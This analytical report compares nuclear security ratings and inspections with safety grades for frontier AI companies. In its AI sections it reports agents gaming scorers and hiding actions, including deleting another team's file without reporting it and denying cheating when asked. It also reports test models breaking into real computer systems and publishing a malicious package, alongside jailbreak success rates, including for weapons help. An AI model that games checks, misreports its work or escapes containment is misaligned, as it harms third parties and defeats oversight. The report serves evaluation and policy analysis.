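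The main objection to the handover is the loss of independence. The 2005 law requires the NRC to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the result. NRC staff said the agency did so through an independent attacking force, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by the NRC, and that none of these applies when the NRC watches an operator's exercise. The commissioners have told the staff to plan the handover by June 2028 and to look for unintended consequences of losing the NRC's equipment and attackers. Lyman calls the change legally dubious. The industry proposed much the same arrangement in the late 1990s, and he recalls that David Orrik, who then led the tests, dismissed it as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping".

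Until 2028 operators may write the detailed scenarios for the NRC's exercises, subject to its approval. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency would still choose the target, and that operators would make the scenarios more realistic because they know their plants better. The industry is also developing a points system that will cap how many features of the design basis threat one scenario can combine. NRC staff concede that this could create the impression that exercises no longer test the full threat. That impression would be correct if a scenario left out some of what a site must be able to withstand.

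The NRC is also dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective". Under the staff's proposal, losing a mock battle would no longer be a violation in itself, though operators would still have to correct the weaknesses it exposed. The staff say the labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over planning, and that artificial features of an exercise can decide who wins. These concerns have some merit, and the IAEA counts letting guards fail without blame as a good practice. But an exercise designed for blameless learning cannot also reassure outsiders, and operators already had their own annual exercises to learn from. The staff acknowledge that the yearly report to Congress will need a new format because there will be no formal outcomes to report. The count of failures, one of the few public measures of how well protection works at nuclear sites, may therefore soon end.

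Other security inspections are also shrinking. NRC staff put the old programme at 287 hours a year for each site. The agency's *Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July, allows about 161. Inspectors will check cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, although it accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power stations in 2025. The NRC expects that number to fall as operators gain experience with fairly new rules. Its staff admit that the longer interval could delay the discovery of problems that operators miss.

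### Model weights

The closest AI equivalent is a staged theft of model weights, in which testers would first have to decide which attackers to imitate. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company could probably stop. Google DeepMind uses this scheme in its safety framework.

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
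|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, when the theft is a top priority |

These levels serve roughly the same purpose for AI companies as the design basis threat does for nuclear sites, except that a company can choose its own level. RAND also lists protective measures for each level. A company could therefore base a claim to SL3 on inputs, by showing that it has adopted the measures, or on a test in which a hired team with the skills of a criminal group tried and failed to copy the weights. RAND recommends hiring outside teams to imitate the relevant attackers, but no AI company seems to have published the result of such a test against a stated level.

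Security test results are harder to publish safely for AI companies than for nuclear power stations. The NRC can announce that two of more than 50 power stations failed without revealing which ones. If it were announced that one of five leading AI companies had failed, attackers would have only five to consider. A company could still publish the level it tested against, how long the attackers had, who employed them and whether it has repaired what they found. One failed break-in during a test would be weak evidence of good protection, as the arithmetic above shows, but companies now publish less than that.

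### Attacking the safeguards

Safeguards against misuse are much easier to test, because anyone who can use a model can try to get past them. People in the field call this red-teaming, and a prompt that gets past the safeguards is a jailbreak. Companies also invite outside testers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sees such assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims, add an independent method and bring in expertise the company lacks.

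In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website that shows results for many companies' models side by side. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on new releases and keeps the questions private so that they do not end up in training data. Like NTI, it needs no invitation to do this, but it measures what a model does.

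Some of the attacks come from public competitions. In the one held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 157,308 attempts (2.8 per cent) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 per cent, and highest against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 per cent.

Even a 0.3 per cent success rate is not very reassuring, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 1,000. In practice attempts are not independent, and a company may block an account that keeps trying. An attacker at a nuclear plant rarely gets a second attempt, so a success rate per attempt that would be excellent for a guard force may be poor for a chatbot.

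Gray Swan also tests whether attacks can get models to help with chemical and biological weapons. A single attempt on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4 per cent chance of succeeding for chemical weapons and a 2.9 per cent chance for biological weapons. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent.

### How often agents cheat

Another of the tracker's benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating to satisfy a scoring system without doing the job properly. This can cause harm without an attacker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model works as an agent through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that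 another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The table shows some of the results beside the Future of Life Institute's company grades. The rates for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
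| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Google DeepMind's C applies both to a model that cheated in one run in twelve and to one that cheated in most runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok 4.7, whose maker got an F. The average rate for the three Google models would be about 30 per cent, which describes none of them. The same company released all three under the same safety framework and the same board, so a customer could not use its governance grade to decide which one to trust with a shared file store.

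The order of the leaders changes too. Anthropic has the better company grade, but OpenAI's models cheated less. Both results can be right because the grade depends partly on whether a company will keep its promises and tell the public when something goes wrong, which test runs can't measure.

Cheating on office chores is relevant to a safety assessment because it may be a warning about how a model will behave when the stakes are higher, a view quoted in Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports this view. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

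### What the tests miss

AI tests largely avoid the shortage of trials that limits force-on-force exercises, because a computer can repeat a scenario thousands of times at little cost. But repeating a scenario doesn't show how a model behaves in situations the testers left out. Gray Swan's score is the average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would have an agent that cheated far more often than 0.8 per cent of the time.

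Other testers have found far more cheating with different tasks. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026, *Every Model Cheats*) ran 22 models through 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked all 1,518 records individually. Under ordinary instructions, 37 per cent of the apparent successes involved cheating. Earlier audits of a well-known hacking benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all records, or 3.4 per cent of successful ones.

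When Kouremetis forbade specific kinds of cheating and threatened automatic failure, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more than before. A cheating rate therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, so a developer could improve its score by changing only the instructions.

Testing one agent at a time may also miss cheating that spreads between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. Companies increasingly use agents in groups, so a model that rarely cheats when tested alone may cheat more often in use.

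Finally, the guards or models being tested may know it. Guards in a force-on-force exercise expect an attack, which probably makes them more alert than on an ordinary night. An AI model may work out from the details of a task that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual, which would make 0.8 per cent too low, or cheat more freely because nothing real seems to be at stake, which would make 62.8 per cent too high. Repeating the test would not correct either error.

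## When good ratings preceded failures

The government had been giving good marks for security to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, when three protesters broke in one night in July 2012. Unlike guards in a staged attack, the plant's guards had no warning.

### Y-12's ratings

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a branch of the Department of Energy (DOE), hires a contractor to run Y-12 and pays it partly according to a yearly evaluation. The table shows the security ratings from NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report for Babcock and Wilcox Y-12 Technical Services, LLC* for the year to September 2011. The third column shows the number of checks that NNSA's local office made, and the last lists some of the problems it noted.

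| Area | Rating | Federal assessments | Problems noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security programme management | Excellent | 220 | Recurring trouble with locks and keys; three events that NNSA had to order the contractor to report as security incidents |
| Information protection | Excellent | 87 | Ten incidents of a kind that points to compromised classified information |
| Cybersecurity | Very good | 88 | A successful attack on an outward-facing application |
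| Personnel security | Very good | 71 | About 200 badges listed in the federal database as terminated |
| Physical security | Good | 96 | The same lock and key trouble, which NNSA's own assessments had raised |

NNSA rated the contractor "Excellent" for information protection in a year with ten such incidents, which suggests that it was mostly grading how well the contractor ran the programme. The achievements it praised included delivering a security plan on time and saving $250,000 a year by removing explosive detection that NNSA thought unneeded.

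Other assessors were also positive. In January 2012 NTI placed the United States 13th of 32 countries in its first index, though a national ranking could hardly reflect the state of one plant's cameras. In May the department's independent inspectors found that Y-12's alarms had a high probability of detecting intruders. Senior NNSA officials considered the site one of the better performers in the weapons complex.

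### The break-in and the inquiries

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, the protesters cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the plant's highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. Guards took them for maintenance workers. One officer checked the area with a movable camera but did not notice the intruders on screen. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. The first officer to drive up saw nobody until the protesters approached his vehicle and surrendered.

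The DOE Office of Inspector General began an inquiry within days. Its report, *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), found that a fixed camera covering where the protesters got in had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature would probably have detected them as soon as they entered the zone around the building, but it was not working either, and nobody could say for how long. Staff had tested such equipment only to see whether it sent a signal, not whether all its functions worked.

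The camera broke down in about January 2012, after the year covered by the ratings in the table. But NNSA headquarters continued to receive positive quarterly reports that drew on the contractors' own assessments, and it used those reports to rate the contractors. Managers and federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but no one worked out the combined effect of the faults. Federal officials told the Inspector General that they could not make the contractor repair equipment if it had identified the fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look.

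According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014), the department had also cut back its independent inspections from 2010 to 2012 and relied more on contractors to monitor themselves. NNSA had certified the contractor's monitoring system at Y-12, although the system did not track false alarms or repair times. Slow repairs contributed to the break-in, as did false alarms, because guards who hear many of them stop taking alarms seriously. In March 2012, federal officials who watched the contractor inspect itself concluded that it was testing some motion sensors inadequately, but other federal officials at the site decided that this was not a vulnerability.

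After the break-in, the department's inspectors wrote that weak oversight and assurance systems had "essentially blinded" NNSA's senior managers, as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023).

The self-assessments, and the federal ratings that drew on them, missed the danger most completely. The test in May 2012 measured performance, and its result was probably correct, since the alarms went off on 28 July and the guards knew it at once. But the test covered only the alarm system, and a site that detects every intruder is still badly protected if the guards respond slowly or don't recognise what they see.

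In its next evaluation, for the year to September 2012, NNSA called the break-in "a major failure" and wrote that the contractor would earn none of the fee available for operations because of it. NNSA still rated operations as satisfactory overall, because the contractor had made repairs in the last two months of the year and had done acceptably in areas such as radiation protection. Although an average can be a fair way to judge a contractor's year, it is a poor measure of security because an intruder needs only one weak point.

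NNSA's defenders could cite a review of the department's other sites with large amounts of weapons-usable material. According to GAO, it concluded that the problems were concentrated at Y-12 and that security elsewhere was adequate. The department's own inspectors led the review, and they had given Y-12's alarms a good result two months before the break-in. But if the review was right, the government's reliance on contractors did not produce the same failure everywhere.

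### Guards who had seen the test

A full mock attack might have exposed the slow response, but Y-12 had a history of unreliable mock attacks. On 26 June 2003 its guards won all four scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, so the federal site manager became suspicious. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the defenders had watched simulations of all four scenarios the day before. They denied that this had affected their actions. The investigators concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

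The investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, or had replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones. Some guards had disabled the laser gear that registers simulated hits by putting the batteries in backwards or smearing mud or Vaseline over the sensors. The investigators found these accounts credible but had no documents to support them, and two employees named as participants denied it.

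The company that supplied the guards had also helped to plan the tests. The Inspector General recommended that the department consider whether one contractor should do both. In August 2012, during the inspection that followed the break-in, an inspector found a test in a guard-force official's patrol vehicle the day before a sample of guards was due to take it. The inspectors had to rewrite the test, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General.

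The cheating in 2003 shows that a performance test can be as unreliable as a self-assessment when the people being tested can influence it, though this does not show that the cheating caused the failure in 2012. The site manager caught the problem because he had an independent prediction to compare with the score. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the guards were excellent. Power stations may face a similar risk from 2028, when operators will run the mock attacks themselves.

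GAO observed in 2013 that the department had a long history of security breakdowns and "an equally long history of instituting remedies". A rating that counts remedies may therefore improve after each failure even if the next failure is not much less likely.

### Davis-Besse

The regulator's good opinion of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio helped a problem grow before its near-accident in 2002. The case involved safety rather than security, since nobody attacked the plant.

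The plant received only green ratings, the best colour, from April 2000, when the NRC introduced its colour-coded system. The NRC had also considered the operator, FirstEnergy, a good performer before then. INPO, the industry's own reviewer, keeps its grades private, so the public cannot check whether it was more critical.

In March 2002, during a shutdown for refuelling and inspection, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes, and the acid had eaten through the six-inch carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the pressurised water at that spot. It was not designed to hold that pressure and had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the reactor could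 have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes many earlier warning signs. Until mid-1998 the reactor's unexplained leakage had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less, but after a repair in 1999 it settled at between 0.15 and 0.25. Air coolers that had seldom needed cleaning had to be cleaned 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 because boric acid kept collecting on them. Filters on the radiation monitors repeatedly clogged, and rust appeared on them. An NRC inspection report described such problems as a "distraction to plant personnel".

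The inspectors did not know that these signs could point to corrosion of the reactor lid. The leakage was also well below the NRC's limit of 1 gallon a minute, so it did not seem urgent. The plant's good rating made closer inspection less likely, because plants that the NRC considered good performers received fewer inspections and its regional office was busy with plants that had known problems. The NRC's task force recorded in its July 2002 meeting notes that inspectors could not go beyond the routine programme unless they already had a finding worse than green.

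The NRC told GAO that it must rely heavily on operators for complete and accurate information. It also rejected GAO's advice to look for early signs of declining safety within a company, arguing that this would take it from regulating plants into managing them. That worry is reasonable, but the NRC did not measure safety culture directly, and it found afterwards that FirstEnergy had put production ahead of safety. For example, the company had spent more than a decade putting off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of its cost. In 2009 the NRC was satisfied that the company had dealt with the organisational problems.

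The leakage rate was an accurate, direct measurement of the plant, so input measures were not to blame for the green ratings. The NRC compared the rate with a fixed limit. Comparing it with the plant's own past rates would have shown that something had changed.

### Doel

In 2014 someone sabotaged the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium, forcing a reactor to shut down and causing about €30 million in damage. According to NTI, investigators spent seven years on the case and confirmed that an insider was responsible, but could not find enough evidence to charge anyone.

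It is harder to say which rating Doel contradicted, because NTI scores countries, not power stations, and the reports of IAEA missions and operators' peer reviews belong to the hosts. Doel is therefore weak evidence about whether ratings are accurate, but it does illustrate the limits of what they can cover. A reviewer can check whether a plant vets its staff and restricts access to important equipment, but it is much harder to tell whether an employee who has passed every check intends to do damage.

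NTI suggests that the failure to charge anyone points to poor arrangements for reporting suspicious colleagues, but missing camera footage or shared access to the equipment could also explain it. Even a strict duty to report suspicious behaviour would not have helped if the saboteur gave no sign beforehand. A country that introduces such a duty after a case like Doel earns points in the index, though nobody can know whether the duty would have prevented the sabotage.

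### The AI break-ins of 2026

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first overall and praised its "solid evaluations" of some dangerous abilities. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI had a broader set of tests and worked with outside testers.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September assessment, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to conceal what they did.

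Other companies had similar cases. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. NTI now cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for nuclear sites to check their cybersecurity at least once a year.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its reviewers could not have known about the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's dates are less clear because 30 July and 9 September are when it told the public, and a break-in may have happened weeks or months before anyone noticed it. But even if one had happened in May, a scorecard could not have counted an incident that the company had not yet found or disclosed. Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts missed one of the four cases.

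The danger was public knowledge. In the introduction to its index, the Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50. A reviewer might therefore have asked how Anthropic kept such a model contained during tests. None of the index's 37 indicators specifically covers this, and the closest is about internal monitoring and control. The institute's survey had only three questions about models used inside the company.

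The index also gives companies credit for running the kind of test that went wrong. Two of its six risk assessment indicators cover tests for dangerous abilities and how hard the testers push a model to reveal them. A company that never tested its models' hacking skills would get a worse grade, even though it would avoid the risk of a model escaping during such a test. These tests are still worth running, because a company is worse off not knowing what its model can do. But the index measures whether companies run the tests, while the incidents resulted from the way they were run.

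An auditor inside the company could have done better, but only by checking the equipment. To check whether a test is isolated, an auditor can spend a few minutes trying to reach an outside website from it. An auditor who only read the company's account of its testing would have had to assume that the isolation worked. Similarly, staff at Y-12 confirmed only that the equipment sent a signal.

The incidents may barely affect Anthropic's next score. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators of current harm equally and lowered the one for major safety incidents by a full grade point, the overall score would fall by 1/54, or about 0.02 points. If the reviewer also raised one of the ten information-sharing indicators by a full point because Anthropic had disclosed the incidents, the score would rise by 1/60, almost canceling the drop. That is defensible, because a scorecard should not lower a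 company's score for disclosure, but anyone following only the score would not learn that models had broken into real systems.

### How much one failure proves

One failure at a well-rated site does not show that the rating is worthless. If poorly rated sites were four times as likely to fail in a given year as well-rated ones, the ratings would help predict failures, but a well-rated site could still fail.

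| Rating | Sites | Chance of failure in a year | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |
| Poor | 20 | 8% | 1.6 |

Half the failures would happen at well-rated sites, even though the rating is a useful guide. Someone who collected only cases where a good rating preceded a failure would find many, and might wrongly conclude that ratings are uninformative. Y-12 and Davis-Besse are two such cases, and they are famous because something went wrong. There are no comparable inquiries into well-rated sites where nothing did.

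Still, the two cases are more than bad luck. A site with a 2 per cent chance of failure will occasionally fail even if its rating is correct, but at these sites the problems existed before the failures exposed them. At Y-12, the reports of sound equipment were already wrong the day before the break-in. At Davis-Besse, acid had been eating into the lid for at least four years, including almost two years of green ratings. The inquiries also traced how errors passed from the contractor's self-assessment into the rating, and how the good rating led to fewer inspections. Evidence of this kind shows a fault in the method, even when there is only one case.

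Differences in disclosure distort comparisons between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had break-ins, and they hold the top four places in the AI Safety Index. If break-ins had struck four of the nine companies at random, the chance of hitting exactly the top four would be 1 in 126. The overlap is probably because these companies build some of the most capable models, test them harder and are more likely to find and report what goes wrong, not because a high safety score makes break-ins more likely. A company that has never searched its transcripts can truthfully say it knows of no incidents, even if some occurred.

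### Finding out whether scores predict failures

A fair test would compare failure rates among high and low scorers, with the same effort to detect failures in both groups. The amount of data needed depends on the size of the difference. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

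where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. With rates of 2 and 8 per cent, n is about 200 site-years. The 20 poorly rated sites in the example would supply these in ten years. Nine AI companies, split evenly between high and low scorers, would take about 45 years, by which time neither the companies nor the index would be recognisable.

The published checks on these scores do not test whether good ratings predict fewer failures. NTI compares its scores with measures such as income and good government, not with records of theft or sabotage. The method the Future of Life Institute describes does not include comparing earlier grades with what the companies did next.

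A study of nuclear security would also struggle to find enough failures. Serious thefts and acts of sabotage are rare, governments may keep them secret, and NTI scores countries rather than the individual sites where failures happen. Safety offers better data because the NRC gives the reactors it regulates annual ratings and records what goes wrong at them. It could therefore check whether plants rated green have fewer serious events. It would need to adjust for how closely it inspects each plant, since a plant that gets less attention will also seem to have fewer problems.

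Researchers who study AI companies could count small failures instead of waiting for large ones. Gray Swan's cheating rates would suit this because they do not depend on what companies disclose. If the models of highly graded companies consistently cheated less in the year after grading, that would be some evidence that the grades are informative. The comparison would still cover few companies, and it would not measure how well they guard their model weights.

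Assessors can also test a rating before anything fails. They could pick a few well-rated sites at random and send inspectors who have not seen the ratings, with authority to switch on the equipment and see what works. At Y-12 in spring 2012, the daily list of broken equipment would have been a good place to start.

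## What would have to be true for the nuclear models to work on AI companies

An unannounced inspector is useful only if the site must admit her, she knows how the equipment should perform, and somebody acts on her report. The nuclear assessments rely on conditions like these, but no assessment meets all of them. The table compares how far six conditions hold in the nuclear field and among frontier AI developers.

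| Condition | Nuclear field | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed standard to review against | Largely met, because governments negotiated a convention and detailed recommendations | Partly met for computer security, but not for misbehaving models, because nobody agrees how to measure that risk |
| Reviewers who are expert but not rivals | Mostly met, because visiting engineers seldom compete for the host's customers | Hard to meet, because much of the expertise sits in a few competing companies |
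| A host that can open every site | Met in law, because a government has authority over its sites, though it usually shows only a few | Partly met, because a company controls its offices but may rent its computers and cannot recall models it has released |
| A description of the threat | Met, because the state writes a design basis threat, though it can choose a weak one | Partly met for theft, because RAND has defined levels of attacker, but each company picks its own |
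| Protection that changes slowly | Mostly met, because fences and buildings last for decades | Met for governance and offices, but not for models, because companies replace them within months |
| A regulator or insurer that acts on the result | Met for American power stations, which have both, but not for IAEA missions, because the host decides what to do | Mostly unmet, because there is no shared insurer and the audit laws are new or narrow |

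### Standards and threats

According to *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016), every item that IAEA reviewers examine corresponds to an article or obligation in the agency's top-level documents, so a host can't dismiss a criticism as one reviewer's opinion. The IAEA had also been publishing recommendations on guarding nuclear material for about twenty years before it sent out its first review team.

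AI reviewers have to work out the standard while they apply it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), two former US government AI officials and a colleague wrote that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Benchmarks stop being informative once every leading model scores near the top, and testers often don't report how uncertain their results are.

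Narrow standards are easier to agree on. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the association of AI developers, proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. The scale considers how much capability the attacker gains, the scope of the jailbreak and how easy it is to use. A reviewer could use such a scale to compare two companies' weaknesses, though someone would still have to decide how many serious weaknesses are acceptable.

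The design basis threat may be the easiest nuclear practice to copy, at least for theft. An AI company choosing between RAND's security levels has to guess whether a foreign intelligence service would make stealing its weights a priority. Its government probably knows more about this and could write a single threat description for all the country's developers, as nuclear regulators do for power stations.

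A misbehaving model needs a different description because the danger comes from inside the company. Nuclear planners already assume that an employee may help the attackers, and AI reviewers could treat the model as the same kind of insider. They would specify what it can do, which systems it can reach and how closely people monitor it, then ask whether the company's controls would stop it. They would need to rewrite this description for each new model, whereas an employee's abilities change little from year to year.

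### Reviewers and rivals

The nuclear field is also short of good reviewers. Nilsson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the IAEA's experts had no certification and that there were far too few qualified people for regular missions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are likely to be an AI watchdog's scarcest resource, because private companies employ more and more of them.

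INPO can borrow staff from other utilities because visiting engineers see few trade secrets. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks at Anthropic could learn a training method worth a great deal of money, even if she tried not to.

Antitrust law is another problem because it restricts what competitors may agree on or tell each other. A review team drawn from rival companies would probably learn about release dates, prices and plans for buying computers. If the companies all then followed the team's advice to delay their models, a prosecutor might see an agreement to limit supply. The companies could reduce this risk by using permanent reviewers who do not work for any of them and by sharing only anonymized lessons.

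Government supervision can also protect an industry association from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions because a federal agency supervised them. An AI association without a supervising agency could not count on the same protection.

### How quickly a review goes out of date

Nilsson and colleagues recommend a cycle of four to six years for IAEA missions. Whether an interval is short enough depends on how long the thing under review lasts. If T is the time between reviews and L is the lifetime of what they assess, then the average age of the latest review, as a share of that lifetime, is

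(T ÷ 2) ÷ L

Suppose a nuclear site replaces its main protection every 20 years and is reviewed every five. The latest review is on average 2.5 years old, or an eighth of the protection's lifetime. If an AI company replaces its main model every four months and is audited yearly, the latest audit is on average six months old, or one and a half lifetimes. Most readers of the audit would be reading about a model the company had already replaced. To match the nuclear figure, the company would need an audit every month.

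Automated tests could keep up that pace, though no visiting team could. If two testers disagree about a public model, a third can also rerun the test. Outsiders can therefore check the assessors as well as the company, which is almost impossible with a staged attack on a reactor or a confidential nuclear review.

This advantage mostly applies to models that the public can use, since companies still decide who may test the rest. Outsiders also cannot test how many employees can copy the weights, but security arrangements like this change slowly enough for a yearly visit to be useful.

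### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum looks much like INPO on paper. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the forum's news list. The forum's *Our mission* says that members fund it through fees and fill its operating board, and that the forum does not lobby.

According to a 2024 version of its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum requires applicants to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and have a record of commitment to safety. This is understandable for a group whose members trust one another with secrets, but it means the forum can exclude a careless company, which then feels no pressure from its peers. INPO's members include every American nuclear operator, good or bad.

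All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025):

- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, such as the methods of people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or hacking.

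Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information voluntarily. The forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, under arrangements meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The forum plans to try sharing with other AI developers.

Members also use the forum to protect their business. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* relays a Bloomberg report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI share information through it about rivals who copy their models by training on those models' outputs. The companies can evidently cooperate when the same thing harms them all.

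The forum describes its work as sharing information, developing best practices and advancing the science of AI safety, and does not present itself as a reviewer of its members. A member can therefore ignore every warning it receives, whereas INPO sends people to inspect its members' plants.

The four companies whose models broke into real computer systems in 2026 had all joined the forum, but its agreement did not oblige them to warn one another. Under INPO's rules, they would have had to report the incidents, and INPO could then have required every member to disconnect its test environments from the internet.

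The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for keeping these functions apart because mixing them produces schemes that are too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight. That is a fair point about a warning system for engineers, who may share less if any message could become evidence against them. But INPO has run both a warning system and oversight for decades, with separate rules for each.

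### A planned standards authority

Some of the same companies now want a stronger body. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed one in July 2026. Companies would submit models for tests of dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. That month the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both plans followed the example of FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision.

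The federal plan stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). In September The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would go ahead with a standards authority without government oversight. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, but the reports did not describe any enforcement powers.

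The authority could help meet two of the conditions in the table, since it would write a common standard and vet the reviewers. It would do little about the lack of a body that acts on the result. FINRA can rely on the Securities and Exchange Commission, and INPO on the NRC, but the new authority would have no such agency to rely on.

It would also start without some important companies. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that the organisers do not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. Some people in the industry fear that the standards could become a barrier for smaller competitors. If the founders wrote rules that only large companies could afford to follow, the safety body would also protect their market, and antitrust authorities might take an interest.

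Its independence is another open question. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking payment from the companies whose debt they rated. It proposes that the AI industry pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the standards.

Appointments could also create conflicts of interest. According to Wallstreetcn, the organisers were considering METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, though they had not approached everyone on their list. If she accepted, the authority would have to keep her out of any decision about certifying METR.

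### What an "IAEA for AI" would do

Many politicians want an international body instead, and the IAEA is the usual comparison. In September 2026 a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). People who ask for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean safeguards, in which inspectors check that nobody is breaking a limit, and seldom mean the agency's peer reviews.

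Nuclear safeguards depend on counting material. A state declares what it has, inspectors measure it, and any gap between the two figures needs an explanation. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to act. Inspectors could not count model weights this way, but they could count the specialised chips that companies use to train models, because the chips are physical objects and come from a few manufacturers.

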